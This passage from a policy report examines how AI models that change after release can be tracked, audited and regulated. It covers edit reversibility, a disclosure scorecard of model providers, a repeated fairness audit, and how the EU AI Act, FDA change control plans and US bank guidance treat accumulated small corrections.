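Corrections stored outside the original weights are far easier to remove. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) keeps edits in small added modules and gives each edit a key. In its examples, deleting a key restored the model's original answer and left the other edits working. In *Engram Injection* (2026), deleting selected entries from a separate memory bank cut recall of those facts from 98 to 1 percent, while recall of the remaining facts stayed at 97 percent.

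#### Keeping checkpoints

The dependable way to undo a mistaken edit to the weights themselves is to restore the last checkpoint stored before it. Engineers can then check which later flags still apply and make those corrections again. In the matrix example, they would find that the second correction was no longer necessary.

Storage is affordable for smaller models. A copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 500 versions take about 8 terabytes. A ROME edit takes much less space because it can be reconstructed from two vectors. A team could therefore save a full checkpoint every so often and only the changes in between. It could then use the hashes to check whether a rebuilt version exactly matches the one that was in service, since even a rounding difference would change the hash.

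### What outsiders can verify now

A customer or regulator usually sees only a model's name and its answers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much companies disclose about changes to a model after release. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models. They scored each company on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary customer access. The average was 44.4 percent. Meta scored lowest, at 21.6 percent, and Cohere scored highest, at 62.9 percent, just ahead of OpenAI.

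| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents identifiers that customers can fix to one version | 5 |
| Allows outsiders to run benchmarks under its terms of service | 3 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders link the model they are using to its safety evaluation | 0 |

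Anthropic does name the tested version, but Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some of its results came from several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 uses the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" and doesn't connect either to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a version customers can select. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months.

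The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Another host, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version, but still has to trust Replicate to run it. Companies could therefore offer much stronger identification than most do.

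One person did the scoring, and a second researcher checked the evidence for each score. The scorecard measures public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records.

#### When should a change be disclosed?

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's abilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or when a dangerous new ability appears. The company would have to repeat the full evaluation.
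- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount. The company would have to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the company changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier or the tools it can use. The company would have to disclose the change within a fixed period.

The proposal leaves the exact thresholds open and warns that companies might tune their models to the test prompts. It also has a gap for models that change by small edits, because its list of components doesn't include the weights. A single edit would therefore require disclosure only if it moved the test results far enough. Publishing a count of weight edits and measuring drift from the last evaluated version would make a long series of small edits visible.

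### Audits that expire

An outside audit can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a fairness audit over 13 months, using 248,400 requests to models from five companies. Each model read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitches in each comparison were identical, but the founders differed in gender, origin and university.

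Only one of the four models from September 2025, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts. In 2025, it gave founders from elite universities an average of 16,950 euros more than other founders. By 2026, the difference was 12,966 euros, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would easily explain, but no single difference passed the strictest statistical test.

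Facchini can't say what caused the change. OpenAI might have altered the hardware, settings or filters around the same weights, and the responses saved in 2025 don't record which model produced them. There was a similar unexplained change in the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose preference for elite universities grew over five weeks under an unchanged identifier. Anthropic's promise of fixed weights doesn't cover infrastructure, filters or default settings, which could have changed. Facchini ran each of these tests only once per date, so the growth could also be normal variation between runs.

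The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, so the original finding was still broadly true, but the size and form of the preference were less stable. With DeepSeek's older model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those who were funded received 30,435 euros more than other funded founders. With the newer model, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to 9,403 euros. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

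Customers can't rely on being warned in time to repeat an audit. Companies' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months, and the companies can edit the documentation that lists them. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the stated period with the actual one, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of six. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026 and disclosed this in a changelog, but a customer who read only the model's answers wouldn't have known.

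Facchini recommends that every response identify the version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. Auditors should also save their own prompts and scoring rules. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the 2025 and 2026 files were identical byte for byte.

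## What does the law require of models that change after release?

The law may require a company to repeat an out-of-date assessment, depending on where it sells the system and what the system does. Suppose a system makes 30 automatic corrections a month. Each one passes the update gate but lowers the system's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, too little for an ordinary test to detect. Accuracy falls by 1.5 points in a month and 18 in a year. Under the main European and American rules, a single correction would rarely trigger a review, but the combined corrections might, depending largely on limits that the company itself set before release.

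### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems that screen job applicants. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lives. The provider, the company that puts a system on the market, must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

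Article 15(4) covers systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This describes error amplification fairly well. It matches less closely the case of a detector that wrongly flags good outputs at random, but the same paragraph also requires resilience to errors and faults in general.

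Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, so it is somewhat unclear whether it covers a customer who misuses a rating button that the company provided. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges in these provisions but concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance.

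Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that requires a new assessment. The article doesn't require a log entry for every weight change. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale and check that it still complies.

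#### When these rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed much of this. The table includes the separate rules for general-purpose models, whose later date comes from the European Commission (2025).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 15, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 12 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
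| Articles 43(4) and 72 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

The August 2026 start date for Articles 43(4) and 72 is misleading, because the July regulation postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. It is hard to see what either article can cover until those rules apply, though Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as applicable since August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until 2 September 2027.

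Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation doesn't specify whether correcting weights changes a system's design. If corrections don't count as design changes, the provider of a recruitment system sold in November 2027 could make 360 of them a year without the system ever having to meet Article 15.

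### When do corrections add up to a new system?

Article 43 requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a recruitment system carries out this assessment itself, so even a full review needn't involve an outsider.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, sets out the Act's definition of a substantial modification: a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

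The provider can't list next year's corrections, because nobody has flagged the outputs yet, but it can describe the procedure and set limits. CERRE's reading is that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Suppose the recruitment system starts at 92 percent accuracy and the provider declares at least 90 percent. The provider could write either of these plans:

- No correction may cost more than 0.1 points. All 360 corrections in the first year meet this limit, and accuracy ends at 74 percent.
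- No correction may cost more than 0.1 points, and total losses may not exceed 2 points from the assessed version. The 41st correction, in the second month, breaks the limit.

Under the second plan, the sum clearly triggers a review. Under the first, a regulator could argue that the 41st correction affects compliance because accuracy has fallen below the declared level. The provider could answer that it foresaw every correction in its plan. The regulator seems to have the better argument, since the initial assessment approved a system with at least 90 percent accuracy, but the Act doesn't settle the point. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is stricter about unplanned changes. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, so a single unplanned correction could trigger one.

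CERRE proposes a periodic check of whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. This would directly address the 30-correction case, but CERRE says regulators should weigh it against the extra work for companies.

Even that check could miss damage to other systems. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier recalibrates the first system under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves for elderly patients. But the other two now receive scores outside the range their suppliers tested. The alarm system may get worse even though nobody has modified it and no single change is substantial.

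#### Who is responsible, and what counts as a test

An employer that buys the recruitment system and substantially modifies it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original company must then cooperate by supplying information and technical access. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the employer to tell the original company about the modification.

A canary release is also legally uncertain. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that trying an updated version on some users of an existing service could count either as research or as deployment of the modified system. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows supervised real-world testing with a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent. A company would struggle to meet these requirements for 30 corrections a month.

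### General-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date. If a model poses systemic risk, which roughly means it is powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale, Article 55 also requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce risks and report serious incidents.

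The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. Its transparency chapter commits them to update their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model. They must also keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

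The code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories must update a model's safety report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks has been materially undermined, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. For their most capable models, they must also send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

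If our system were one of these models, a single correction would probably not require a new safety report. The six-monthly update would cover about 180 corrections, so the code provides a check on their combined effect. Between updates, however, signatories decide for themselves which changes are material. Abraham and Bucknall criticise governance frameworks, including the Act and the code, for using words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or repeat its evaluation.

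A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one if the change is significant enough. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. If each correction used a billionth of the original computation, a company making 30 corrections a month would take more than 900,000 years to reach that threshold. The threshold may identify large retraining projects, but it won't detect damage from small edits.

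### Medical devices in the United States

American law has the clearest procedure for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, if the device remains safe and effective and its intended use stays the same.

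The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- A description of the modifications, including how often the manufacturer will make them and whether software will make them automatically.
- A modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests each version must pass, and how updates will reach users.
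- An impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each modification, how the modifications affect one another, and their combined effect.

Suppose our system reads medical scans. A plan to correct whatever doctors flag would probably be too open-ended, because under the guidance a plan should cover a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. The FDA would be more likely to accept a plan to adjust the system for new types of scanner, with fixed test data and a minimum accuracy for each version. None of the 30 monthly corrections made under that plan would need a new submission. A correction that failed the tests could not go into service, and one outside the plan might need its own submission.

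The FDA therefore uses the impact assessment to consider the combined effect of the corrections before the first one is made. Whether that combined effect triggers anything later depends on the protocol. To prevent bio-creep, the protocol needs a minimum based on the authorised version. The statute already protects against one form of bio-creep. If a company seeks clearance for a new device on the grounds that it is equivalent to an existing one, it must use the version of the existing device that the FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan, so a device that has declined can't become the standard for the next one.

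### Banks in the United States

Banking supervisors offer much less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It covers conventional machine-learning models, such as one that predicts loan defaults, but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a bank's chatbot, because these technologies are new and changing quickly.

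Nagaraj argues that model risk guidance assumes the model in service is the one validators examined. He calls the difference between the last validated version and the current one the Continuous Validation Gap. With yearly validation, our system could receive 360 corrections before validators examined it again.

Under the new guidance, the timing of validation should depend partly on how often and how extensively a bank changes its model. But the section on monitoring is about changes in products, clients and markets, and it presents adjusting the model as an option to consider after performance has deteriorated. Nagaraj's criticism therefore still seems largely right.

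If our system predicts loan defaults, the guidance doesn't require a review, whether the system has had one correction or 360. Its recommendation to assess risk "in aggregate" refers to risks shared by several models, such as reliance on the same data, and not to the accumulated changes to one model. A bank that compares predictions with actual defaults should eventually notice the decline. But borrowers may take a year or more to default, and by then the system could have lost 18 points. A bank could address this by setting its own limit on total change since the last validation. Supervisors can act against unsafe practices or violations of law even if the guidance doesn't cover them.

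### Can the existing categories stretch?

CERRE argues for interpreting the present rules carefully. Frequent updates are normal in AI development, and companies might delay improvements if every update risked a new assessment. The AI Act already allows for planned changes, and regulators could add examples, performance thresholds and the periodic check for accumulated drift. The FDA's plans are good evidence that advance approval can work when a device has a defined purpose and measurable performance. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the project and have an interest in lighter rules, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

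The argument is weaker for general-purpose systems. CERRE itself points out that they usually have no initial assessment that fixes their purpose, so there is no baseline for deciding whether a change is substantial.

Wilf-Townsend gives the best reasons to expect new rules will be necessary. Under laws such as the AI Act and California's SB 53, the amount of computation used to train a model helps determine whether it needs closer regulation. That measure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities after release. If each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users, and an audit of the original will reveal little about any of them.

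Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent probably couldn't have detected the change, and the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might monitor individual copies or restrict how developers allow models to change, but acknowledges that all of this is speculative.

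Nagaraj points out that, under both approaches, a company has a reason not to report a significant change if reporting it means the company must stop using the model. Stricter rules on corrections could therefore lead companies to keep less honest records, unless regulators can also inspect the weights.

The existing categories seem adequate for the 30-correction system, because one company controls the weights, can keep the assessed version, and can measure the total change against it. Regulators would mainly need to require a limit on that total, which they could do through guidance on Article 43(4) and through the FDA's review of each plan. American banking supervisors would also have to extend their guidance to generative models. Wilf-Townsend's case for new rules is much stronger for models that learn separately from each user, because there may be millions of versions to compare, and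 monitoring the models could mean monitoring what users do with them.
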